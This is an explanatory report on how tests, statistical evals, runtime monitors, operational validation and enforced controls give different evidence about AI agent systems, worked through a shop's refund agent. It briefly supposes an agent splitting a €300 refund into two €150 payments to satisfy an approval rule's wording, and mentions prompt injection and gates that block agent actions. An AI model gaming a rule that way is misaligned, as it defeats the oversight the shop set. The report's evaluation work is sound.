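# Tests, Evals, Verification, Validation and Controls: Five Kinds of Evidence About AI Agent Systems

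## Agent systems and the five questions asked about them

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user an answer to read, an agent can look up an order, edit a file or pay out money, then choose its next action based on the result. Companies use agents to write code, do web research, operate office software and deal with customers, and someone at each company has to decide whether a particular agent is fit to use.

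Someone making a decision about an agent system tends to get a mix of passing tests, a score on trial tasks, monitoring logs, pilot results and a list of safeguards. Even when every item is sound, the decision can be hard because the items are evidence about different things. A passing test is about code, a score measures how often something happened under trial conditions, and a log records past runs. The terms add to the difficulty, because "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" have standard meanings in several professions, and those meanings conflict.

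### What belongs to the agent system

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, 1,000 of them for more than €200. The shop requires a recorded human approval for any refund above €200.

The model is one of six parts of such an agent, though people usually identify the agent by its model. The prompt is the text, including the refund policy, that the shop's engineers put before every conversation. The tools are the functions the model can call to find an order, look for an approval or issue a refund. Permissions determine what those calls can do, for instance whether the agent's account at the payment provider can send €5,000 or only €200. The surrounding code, called the harness or scaffold, passes the model's calls to the tools, returns the results and retries when a connection drops. The environment is whatever the agent encounters while it works, including the order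 database, the customers and the employee who approves large refunds. "Agent system" below means all six together, and changing any of them makes a different system to assess.

This is wider than common usage. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together. But replacing the €5,000 account with the €200 one makes the largest single payment that can go wrong twenty-five times smaller, while leaving the model and harness unchanged. Evidence about what the system can do to the shop therefore has to mention the account. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline by the US government's standards institute, similarly warns that an organisation that assesses security on the model alone gets findings that leave out areas such as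 infrastructure and so don't reflect the security of the system.

Scores can mislead in the same way. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model appeared to do better than an older one. The newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned, and these caps happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The difference in scores came from the combination of the model and the faulty harness, so anyone who attributed it to the model alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

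So a result for the refund agent needs a label giving the date, model version, prompt, tools, account limit, code release, and types of customers and orders. In Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), the engineer Andrew Donheiser notes that a model update or an edited prompt can change which tools an agent picks without any code change for a reviewer to see. NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound, and AI results especially, because the environment also changes. If the shop starts selling phones as well as phone cases, its agent has a new environment even if no engineer has changed the system.

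### Why one request can give different runs

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to finish. Its trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. Two runs that start from the same customer message can have quite different traces, and this is normal.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a chatbot, this leads to slightly different wording. In an agent, some of the text is a tool call, so the random draw can also change what the agent does. If the model looks up the order first in one run but asks the customer for a photograph first in another, it computes every later step in the two runs from different information. Anthropic's engineers add that mistakes can propagate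 and compound over many turns for the same reason.

Small variations add up quickly. If the model takes its most likely action with probability 0.95 at each of ten steps, the chance that a run follows the most likely path throughout is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Many of the other runs may also end well, because there is more than one decent way to handle a refund, but someone who has watched one run can't be sure what the next customer will get.

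Engineers can set the software to take the most probable token every time. This removes the random sampling, but runs can still differ because customers phrase their replies differently, records change, and tools time out. Some of the variation also comes from the people doing the checking. In *Building an internal agent*, lethain reports a very strong signal when an agent's trial tasks all passed or all failed, but most runs fell somewhere in between. lethain attributes a big part of this to sloppy trial prompts and sloppy mock tool results.

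One good run is therefore one observation. In *evals are not flaky tests*, the engineer t0yv0 (2025) compares running an agent to tossing a biased coin. The agent succeeds with some unknown probability p, and a pass helps estimate p but does not prove that the agent "gets it right".

A trace can also differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by writing that it has booked a flight, but the evaluator needs to know whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, anyone checking the refund agent needs the payment records as well as the agent's message.

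### Five questions about the refund agent

The shop's rule about large refunds is an obligation, meaning a stated rule that the system must keep. A program could not check this rule as written. It does not specify whether approval must come before the payment or can be recorded later the same day, or whether an approval for €250 covers a payment of €340. A specification is the set of obligations written precisely enough to check. Suppose the shop decides that before any payment above €200 goes out, the approvals register must contain an entry by a named employee for that order and for at least the amount of the payment.

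With that in hand, people can ask five different things about the agent.

| Kind of evidence | Question about the refund agent | Form of the answer | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test | Does the function that compares amounts with the limit return "approval needed" for €200.01 and "not needed" for €200.00? | Pass or fail | Whether the model will ever call that function, and what it does with the reply |
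| Statistical eval | In what share of 500 trial requests does the agent refund the right amount, with approval where the rule demands one? | A rate, with a margin of uncertainty | Which live requests will go wrong, and whether the trial requests resemble them |
| Runtime verification | In this run, did a matching approval precede the €340 payment? | A verdict on one run | What happens in other runs, and whether the rule is a sensible one |
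| Operational validation | Do the shop's own customers get the money they are owed, in reasonable time, with work its staff can manage? | A judgement of fitness for this use | Rare failures that did not turn up during the trial period, and fitness for any other shop |
| Enforced control | Can €340 leave the account without a matching approval, whatever the model asks for? | Prevention, within the control's reach | Whether the payments that do go through are correct, and whether the control itself works |

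One bad run shows how these differ. Suppose the agent pays a customer €340 without looking for an approval. The test of the comparison function still passes, because the function is correct even though the agent didn't call it. Last month's eval gave a 97% success rate, which is consistent with an occasional failure like this one. A program that reads the trace reports a violation, but only after the money has gone. The customer is delighted, so a satisfaction survey may count the case as a success. A working control in front of the payment tool would have stopped the payment. It would not have shown whether the customer was owed €340, and a shop that relied on it alone could keep paying undeserved refunds of €190.

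In Donheiser's more mundane example at Red Hat, an engineer ships an update that passes every unit test (a check on one small piece of code), but in production the agent starts running a web search whenever a customer types "Hello". The tests worked as intended, but they used canned replies in place of the model, so they never checked the model's choices.

### Building the product right, and the right product

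Software engineers had terms for some of these questions long before language models. Most of them still learn the distinction Barry Boehm gave in 1984, in which the verification question is "Am I building the product right?" and the validation question is "Am I building the right product?"

The slogans are better than the formal definitions that came with them. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, quotes the definitions from Boehm's paper. Verification determines whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements from the previous phase. Validation checks, at the end of development, whether the software complies with the software requirements. Read strictly, neither definition covers whether the written requirements were any good. The slogan for validation does cover this, which is why people remember it.

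An agent can meet the refund specification above and still not do what the shop needs. For example, it could pay €300 as two refunds of €150, which follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. Or it could follow the rule as intended, but 1,000 customers a month wait for their money because the only employee who may approve large refunds works only on Tuesdays.

An agent can also fail an eval and still serve its user well. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the booking policy. The run failed the eval as written, but Anthropic judges that the model found a better solution for the user. An airline might object to customers getting round its policy, so someone has to decide whose purpose the system serves before validation can begin.

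Practitioners have never separated verification and validation as much as textbooks do. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin for truth and "validation" to the Latin for being worth something, but reports that practitioners treated "V&V" as a single concept and did not try to separate their activities under the two headings.

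### The standards bodies' definitions

In its 2025 outline, NIST tries to organize the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI. Evaluation is the broadest of the four. It covers any determination, by numbers or by description, of whether or how far something meets a set of criteria, as long as the evaluator uses a defined and documented method. Verification and validation are types of evaluation with particular goals, which NIST defines using wording from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management. Verification ensures that the outputs of design and development meet the input requirements, and validation ensures that the resulting product meets the requirements for its intended use. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining measurable characteristics.

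According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, while verification doesn't. A vendor can therefore verify a refund agent against a client's specification, but it cannot validate the agent for a shop it knows nothing about, even if many other shops are satisfied with it.

In this scheme, verification and validation are goals and testing is a method, so an engineer can run a test for either goal. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems*, a specification from the two main international standards organisations, likewise maps testing processes onto both the verification and validation stages of an AI system's life cycle.

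Other standards reverse NIST's hierarchy. IEEE (2004), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, treats verification and validation together as the broad process, which includes analysis, evaluation, review, inspection, assessment and testing. A supplier who reports "evaluation" under one scheme and a buyer who reads it under the other will disagree about how much work the supplier did. Hugging Face (2025), the company behind a large public repository of AI models, objected that AI evaluation isn't limited to NIST's four terms and also includes benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. NIST's umbrella category can include all of these, though its four-word label doesn't name them.

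None of this is settled yet. At the end of July 2026, the proposed standard was still a draft outline on NIST's project page. In August, NIST published a separate draft, AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), as it is titled, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, and covers agentic systems among others. NIST accepted comments until 6 October and asked first about the definitions and uses of the same four terms.

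Larry Marks, a risk and compliance adviser, writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) that the draft sets no standard list of tests for every system to pass. Instead, organisations state their objectives, define what to measure, measure it, and then question the results. Marks also highlights a warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. His own question to a manager who holds a passing result is "But what exactly passed?" That seems the right question whatever the terms turn out to mean, and it matters most when someone has reduced all the evidence to a single score, a practice that has serious defenders as well as critics.

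### Tests against evals

Engineers who build agents mostly ignore this hierarchy and simply contrast unit tests with evals. Portia Labs' *What are evals*, a page of product documentation, describes unit tests as deterministic checks of internal logic that end in pass or fail. It says evals assess observable behaviour over many cases, tolerate variability, and often give a grade between 0 and 1. t0yv0's biased coin reflects the same contrast.

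The distinction between tests and evals reflects a real difference, which NIST's scheme blurs. One of NIST's examples of *testing* is scoring an AI system on how many inputs from a dataset it answers with the canonical response, which almost any agent engineer would call an eval.

Engineers don't keep to their own distinction between tests and evals either. Anthropic's guide defines an eval as "a test for an AI system". Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* describes "rule-based evals", in which ordinary code makes a pass-or-fail check, such as whether a colour is in the right format. In Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, behavioural evaluations "function like integration tests", which check whether parts of a program work together.

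Red Hat's "behavioral tests", the most instructive mixture, send fixed queries to the live agent and compare the tools it called with the expected ones. Red Hat lists them as deterministic because the comparison is deterministic, but the agent's behavior can vary between runs, so the harness sends each query eight times by default and requires a minimum success rate. In Donheiser's example the minimum is 85%, which means at least seven correct runs out of eight. The procedure therefore estimates a rate from eight observations and applies a pass mark to it. By the binomial formula, an agent that picks the right tool exactly 85% of the time would get seven or eight right in about 66% of attempts, so a nightly test would fail about one night in three with nothing changed. Donheiser tells readers to expect occasional false failures near the threshold.

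Even the abbreviations can have more than one meaning. Red Hat uses pass@k to name a procedure with k attempts, while Anthropic's guide uses it for the chance of *at least one* success in k attempts. For an agent that picks the right tool half the time, Anthropic's pass@8 is 99.6%, but the agent's chance of passing Red Hat's check is 3.5%. A buyer who sees "pass@8" on a slide should ask which definition it uses.

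The useful distinction, then, is whether whatever is being examined can behave differently when it gets the same input again. If it can't, one pass is enough to establish the result for that input. Otherwise, a pass is only one sample of its behavior, however strict the grading rule.

### The words from here on

A *deterministic test* is a repeatable check that passes or fails against a fixed expected result. In an *eval*, someone runs the agent on many tasks, often repeatedly, to estimate how often something happens. A *grader* (a script, a model or a person) decides whether each run counts as a success. This report uses the full word "evaluation" as an umbrella term, as the standards bodies do. Red Hat's behavioural tests are evals under these definitions.

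*Runtime verification* means checking the trace of an actual run, live or afterwards, against a formal specification. This is narrower than verification in Boehm's or NIST's sense. NIST's outline acknowledges that formal verification of large models, a mathematical proof of how they will behave, is not generally achievable, which is a good reason to examine runs one at a time. The program that examines them, called a *monitor*, reports violations but does not itself stop them. *Operational validation* means finding out whether the system serves its intended purpose for its real users and conditions, which is close to Boehm's second slogan.

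An *enforced control* is a mechanism outside the model that prevents or limits an action regardless of the model's output. A *gate* is an enforced control that allows or refuses a proposed tool call before any other program carries it out. NIST's four terms don't cover controls, which is reasonable because a control is a mechanism and needs its own evidence.

These categories describe uses of a tool, and one tool can have several. For example, a short script might take a payment and the approvals register and return "violation" when the payment is above €200 and has no matching entry. An engineer who runs it on two invented records and compares the output with the expected answer is running a deterministic test of the script. The script is part of the grader in an eval when it checks the traces of 500 trial requests, a monitor when it checks last night's real traces, and a gate when it sits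 between the model and the payment tool and can block payments. A supplier can truthfully list the script four times in a safety document, but an error in how it matches approvals to orders would affect all four entries.

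## Deterministic tests: whether the code keeps a stated rule

A shop that uses one script as grader, monitor and gate first needs to know whether the script applies the refund rule correctly. An engineer can check this with a deterministic test.

A deterministic test needs a rule, a fixed input, an expected result and a comparison that ends in pass or fail. In this example, the shop's rule is that a payment above €200 needs an entry in the approvals register for the same order and at least the same amount. For the input, the engineer invents a payment of €200.01 on order 1001 and an empty register. The engineer has to work out the expected result, "violation", from the rule, because a result copied from the script's output would only test whether the script has changed.

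### Nine refunds around €200

The most informative amounts to test are those closest to the limit. If a programmer types "at least 200" where the rule says "more than 200", the script will be wrong only for refunds of exactly €200.00. Combining three amounts with three states of the register gives nine tests. Every approval in these tests is for €250, and the table gives the expected results.

| Payment on order 1001 | No approval | Valid approval for order 1001 | Approval for another order |
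|---|---|---|---|
| €199.99 | OK | OK | OK |
| €200.00 | OK | OK | OK |
| €200.01 | Violation | OK | Violation |

The engineer might write only the six tests in which the refund has either no approval or a valid one. A script that accepts *any* entry in the register, without checking the order number, would pass all six. In use, it would accept one customer's approval for every other large refund. Of the nine tests, only the one for a €200.01 refund with an approval for another order catches this mistake.

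The nine passing tests show that this release of the script gives the right answer for nine inputs. An engineer who reads the code can reasonably infer that it also handles €150 and €900 correctly, because it treats all amounts on the same side of the limit alike. But a script that ignored the approved amount would also pass all nine tests, then allow a €340 payment on a €250 approval, so that part of the rule is still untested. The rule also doesn't specify whether one approval can cover two payments, so the engineer has no expected result for that case until the shop decides.

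No language model runs during these tests. The engineer supplies the inputs, so all nine would pass even if the model never looked for an approval or turned away customers who are owed money.

Programmers usually write a table like this as a parametrized test, one test function that runs once for each set of inputs. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 28.7% of the tests sampled from agent frameworks (reusable code for building agents) and 26.1% of those from finished applications. Earlier research put the figure for traditional software at about 9%.

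### The parts of an agent that engineers can test

Much of an agent system is ordinary code, which returns the same output for the same input, so an engineer can test whether it keeps a stated rule. One test cuts the connection halfway through a payment and checks that the harness's retry doesn't pay the customer twice. Another checks the parser, which turns the model's text into a tool call. If the model writes an amount as "340,00", the parser may read it as €340 or reject the call, but it must not read it as €34,000.

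Deterministic tests suit permission checks particularly well because the rules are usually already written down. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests for browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. Its developers check that the software blocks prohibited domains, that login text inside a web address doesn't bypass the block, and that password fields are removed from the agent's snapshots of web pages.

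Engineers test the code that handles the model's output by replacing the model with a fake. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) presents this technique, called mocking, as a way to make an agent's runs reproducible. For the refund agent, the fake could be a few lines of code that always return the same tool call, a payment of €340 on order 1001. The engineer leaves the register empty, starts the agent and checks that no payment reaches the payment provider. A fake can also make calls that a real model makes too rarely to wait for, such as a refund of minus €50.

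Engineers can also record the model's replies in a real run and play them back after each change to the code. This is a good way to make sure a bug stays fixed. But a recording from March contains replies from the model used then, so it can't show how the current model would respond.

This method mostly can't test the model's choices. Some engineers turn off random sampling so that a test can expect one exact answer, though Hasan and colleagues found this in fewer than 1% of the tests they sampled. Even if the model then gave the same reply every time, a pass would cover only one exact conversation. An engineer can read one comparison in the script and see that a result for €200.01 also holds for €900, but a language model has no comparable line to read. How it handles "my case arrived cracked" doesn't show how it will handle "the case was broken when it came".

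### What developers test

Developers test the ordinary code much more than they test the model or the prompts. Hasan and colleagues classified 377 test functions from 39 frameworks and 382 from 439 applications. Tools, parsers, databases and similar components accounted for about 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. Tests of the model made up about 5% in each group, and tests of prompts about 1%.

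The study treats the neglect of prompts as a blind spot and recommends regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. The risk is real, but a deterministic test can only confirm that the text sent to the model still contains the €200 limit. A shop mostly wants to know whether the model follows the prompt, which requires an eval. For the same reason, the 5% figure for models is less alarming than it looks. Another reason is that the sample consisted of unit tests, so it may leave out evals that teams run separately.

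However, many projects seem to have no evals. Dai and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, tests of security or safety boundaries in 60.5%, and evals, benchmarks or similar trials in 49.7%. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file steers the agent away from its user's wishes. These figures are shares of projects in which the reviewers found any such test, so a project with one test of a permission check counts as much as a project with hundreds.

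### Moving the rule out of the model

Engineers can make more of a system testable by moving decisions from the model into code. *Evals are not tests* (Panayotov, 2026) argues that any rule that must always hold belongs in tested code, because a test can verify that the code keeps the rule. An eval only estimates how a model tends to behave, and that behavior can't be guaranteed. The model can still take part if tested code checks its output. On this view, the size of the eval a team needs measures how much the team relies on the model.

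Panayotov's example is an agent that helps a bank investigate breaks, or mismatches between records. The developers turned a written bank policy into a specification and derived sixty test obligations from it before they connected a model. That left the model to write up its findings. A script can check even this part, by testing whether every figure appears in the record the agent cites. In Panayotov's illustration of a nightly eval, 298 of 300 findings pass this check. A team can use such a score to reject a bad change to the prompt, but it can't use an average to decide whether a particular break is safe to close.

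The €200 rule is easy to handle this way. The model can read the customer's complaint and propose an amount, and the script can check for the approval.

Other rules are harder to move into code, partly because someone has to write them down, including what happens when two of them conflict. Panayotov argues that most dependence on evals comes from incomplete requirements, with teams measuring what tends to happen because they find it hard to say what must be true. That is plausible for rules about amounts and approvals. Panayotov also accepts that some behaviour will always stay in the model, where no test can check it.

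Some rules must always hold, but nobody knows how to write them as code. For example, the shop may insist that its agent never promise a customer something the shop doesn't offer. If the agent writes "we'll sort something out for you", people could disagree about whether that is a promise, and comparing amounts won't settle it. In Panayotov's demonstration, a person reviews the agent's prose in every case. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month may not be able to afford that, and would then have to use an eval for a rule it considers absolute.

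Moving a rule into code also works only if every payment goes through that code. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 projects they studied had overlapping routes to similar powers, so a check on one route might not cover another.

Panayotov works for JUXT, a consultancy that develops Allium, an open-source language for writing specifications. The bank demonstration relied on Allium, and JUXT stands to gain if more companies decide they need specifications. The evidence also comes from the firm's own demonstration, which didn't compare teams that worked this way with teams that didn't. Still, the central argument doesn't depend on the demonstration, because a rule that must always hold is broken if it holds only 298 times out of 300.

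### Coverage and the faults that tests miss

Even well-chosen tests usually try only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In a 1972 lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs. One of his examples was a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 570 years.

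Testing every input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, an exception that the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* says Dijkstra also recognised. The refund script comes fairly close to being testable this way. With 500,000 amounts up to €5,000 in whole cents and three states of the register, there are 1.5 million cases, which a computer can run quickly. But a real register can have many more than three states, and the engineer would need expected results that didn't come from the script.

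Engineers more often measure coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches (the possible outcomes of each decision) that run during the tests. Coverage is good at revealing untested code but much worse at showing whether the tests would catch a fault. In a simple version of the refund script, three tests are enough to run every line and branch: €199.99 with no approval, €200.01 with a valid approval, and €200.01 with none. All three would pass even if the script wrongly demanded approval at €200.00 and ignored order numbers.

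Mutation testing is a stricter measure than code coverage. A tool inserts small faults into the code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and counts how many make a test fail. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to ten large open-source agents, concentrating on the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of that code's lines and 41% of its branches, and caught 34% of the inserted faults. The share of faults caught ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 71% for the programming agent Kimi Code. Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the lines of this code, so many of the faults they missed were probably in code they had run.

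Xiong and colleagues link Kimi Code's good results to its reusable fakes, which send the harness correctly formed model replies in a realistic order. In a sample of decisions in the ten agents' code, the tests had tried every outcome for half of the policy checks, but for only 18% of the decisions about recovering from errors and 14% of those about what the agent should do next. To test the last two kinds of decision, an engineer may have to recreate everything that happened earlier in a run.

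The researchers also built a tool that generates tests for this kind of code. It found 88 previously unknown bugs in the agents. Of 250 historical bugs, it detected 43, fewer than one in five, while the best existing tool detected two.

### When the expected result is wrong

A test can also have the wrong expected result. Panayotov describes taking over a trade data warehouse with fewer than a hundred tests and adding tests that recorded what it already did, "wrong behaviour included". These tests were meant to ensure that deliberate changes had no side effects. The warehouse eventually had 1,900 tests, and its launch went smoothly. But tests like these pass when the system repeats an old mistake, so at least some of the early tests passed while the system was breaking a rule it should have kept.

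In other cases the expected result is too specific. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, with 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a bug description and the project's code, and its fix counts as a success only if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three experts reviewed every problem before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation and so rejected many correct repairs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description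 didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

The tests for one problem, from the Python code checker pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In a problem from the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover all three bugs that the original repair fixed, but the model gets a description of only one.

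The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 had struggled with and where one would expect to find bad tests. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, which is still a lot of bad tests to remain after three expert reviews. The projects' own developers had written each test to check one specific change, and requiring a particular function name does no harm for that purpose.

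OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that incomplete repairs can pass. Human reviewers chose this problem more often than any other for 9.4% of the 731 tasks. Even a sound test doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which is a matter for operational validation.

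### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

Coding agents often write a program and its tests together, which makes wrong expected results harder to notice. If an agent misreads the limit as €2,000, it may write a script that allows a €1,500 refund without approval and a test that expects the same result. Even an agent that reads the rule correctly may test only the cases it had in mind when writing the code.

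In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured how much a separate set of tests adds. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 precise specifications for three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. This "builder" wrote a program and its own tests. A "verifier", the same model without access to the builder's conversation, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the program. They repeated this five times for each service, which produced 15 programs. To compare the tests, they ran them on 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault.

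The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average and the verifier's 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user, even in a new login session. The builder's code did this in every run, but the builder's tests never checked it. Across this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests detected the fault in none of ten chances, and the verifier's tests in six.

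GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests did. The study included only one such pairing, so its results don't separate the effect of using a different model from any difference in the two models' skill at writing tests.

The independent tests also rejected good work. All 15 programs passed the study's hidden tests, so an ideal release check would have let them all through. A check that required programs to pass all of the verifier's tests blocked 14. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' harness, which ran parametrized tests without supplying any inputs, so they failed on every program. The nine refund tests would have failed for the same reason. With the defect corrected, the check blocked eight programs. When the researchers counted only tests that the reference version of each service passed, it blocked two, both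 over unusual passwords that the specification neither allowed nor ruled out.

A single wrong test is enough to block a release, which helps explain why 8 of the 15 programs were blocked even though only 0.7% of the verifier's tests had a wrong expected result. If a suite has 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. A company that adds independent tests therefore also needs someone to investigate failures before treating them as faults in the program.

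The study couldn't measure how often either set of tests would stop a bad release, because the builder never produced a faulty program. The results might also differ for larger systems or vaguer specifications. The harness defect was discovered because the builder disputed the failures. In one booking run, it replied that the verifier's tests had run without their arguments, and it left its program unchanged.

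## Statistical evals: how often the agent succeeds or fails

No deterministic test can establish whether the refund agent will look for an approval before it pays out €340, because that depends on the model. The shop can instead run the agent on many requests, count the failures, and work out how far to trust the count.

### From last month's requests to a rate

An eval starts with a population, meaning all the requests the shop wants to know about, such as the 10,000 refund requests in an ordinary month. An engineer draws 500 of them at random and rebuilds each as a task, with the customer's opening message, a copy of the order database, an approvals register and the correct outcome. Another language model can play the customer for the rest of the conversation.

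The random draw matters a lot because tasks written from memory would resemble the complaints that engineers happen to remember, and the rate would describe only those. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists unrepresentative tasks among thirteen common causes of misleading agent scores. Another cause on the list is a one-sided set, in which every task calls for the agent to act. If every customer in the trials were owed money, an agent that paid everyone would get a perfect score.

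Every run needs a fresh copy of the environment. If one run leaves an approval in the register, the next run on the same order may pass because of it. Leftovers can also lower scores, for instance by filling the disk. Either way, the runs are no longer independent, and the arithmetic below assumes that they are.

A script can grade the refund amount by reading the payment records after the run. A script can't grade whether the agent explained a refusal politely, so engineers tend to give that question to another model, with written criteria, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. Model judges have known biases. El Filali and Bedar list preferences for the first answer, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own model family. They suggest letting the judge reply "Unknown" when it has too little evidence. They also prefer pass or fail to marks from 1 to 5, because people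 draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 485 of the 500 tasks. The estimated success rate is 97%, and its standard error (roughly, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate) is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500), or about 0.8 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a 95% interval of about 95.5% to 98.5%. At 10,000 requests a month, that means about 150 to 450 wrong outcomes. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample, so a bad grader or a new kind of customer could put the true rate well outside it.

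### No violations in 300 runs

Only a tenth of the shop's requests are for more than €200, so a random sample of 500 would include about 50 of them. To check the approval rule, the engineer draws 60 large requests separately and runs the agent five times on each. The agent never breaks the rule in the 300 runs.

The formula above now gives a standard error of zero, as if the engineer knew for certain that the agent never breaks the rule. A more useful number is the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean record. If the agent breaks the rule in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs show no violation is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

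(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300 the bound is about 1.0%. If the true rate were any higher, the engineer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.)

But the engineer drew only 60 requests. If one large request in thirty comes from a customer who paid with a gift card, and the agent always skips the approval for those, the chance that 60 random requests include none of them is (29/30)^60, or about 13%. With no gift-card requests in the sample, the engineer could run each task five hundred times and never see the fault. Treating the 60 tasks as the independent units gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), about 4.9%.

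Both bounds are correct. The 1.0% bounds the agent's average violation rate over these particular 60 requests, while the 4.9% bounds its rate over large requests in general. The 4.9% bound holds however the failures cluster, provided the engineer drew the 60 at random. If failures were spread evenly over all requests, the 1.0% bound would hold in general too, but an engineer who has seen no failures can't know how they are spread.

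At 1,000 large requests a month, the smaller upper bound allows up to about 10 violations a month and the larger up to about 49, though the true rate could be zero. A supplier who reports "300 runs, no violations" should therefore also report the number of tasks.

The engineer could have got the 1.0% bound for large requests in general by drawing 300 different requests and running each once, though these would have taken longer to prepare. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 different requests with no violations, and that could still mean one violation a month.

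### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, draws the same distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

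Evaluators often report one percentage without specifying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, and the choice affects the margin of error. A common method divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because differences between questions add no uncertainty when the set of questions is fixed. The work compared methods on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who picked the higher scorer from such a pair would have little reason to expect better results on new questions.

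The report recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression common in other fields, to jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals than plain averages. It also separates how much results vary between questions from how much they vary on the same question, which an average hides. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table tasks, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent on any given question. On the logic tasks, the questions differed less and the models were less consistent on each one.

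All three benchmarks in this analysis consist of questions and answers, not agent tasks. "Generalised" here covers only questions similar to the benchmark's. Even a very narrow interval from an airline benchmark does not apply to a shop that sells phone cases.

NIST also published a draft practical guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

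In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two agents with identical accuracy can fail in very different ways.

### Two agents that average 80%

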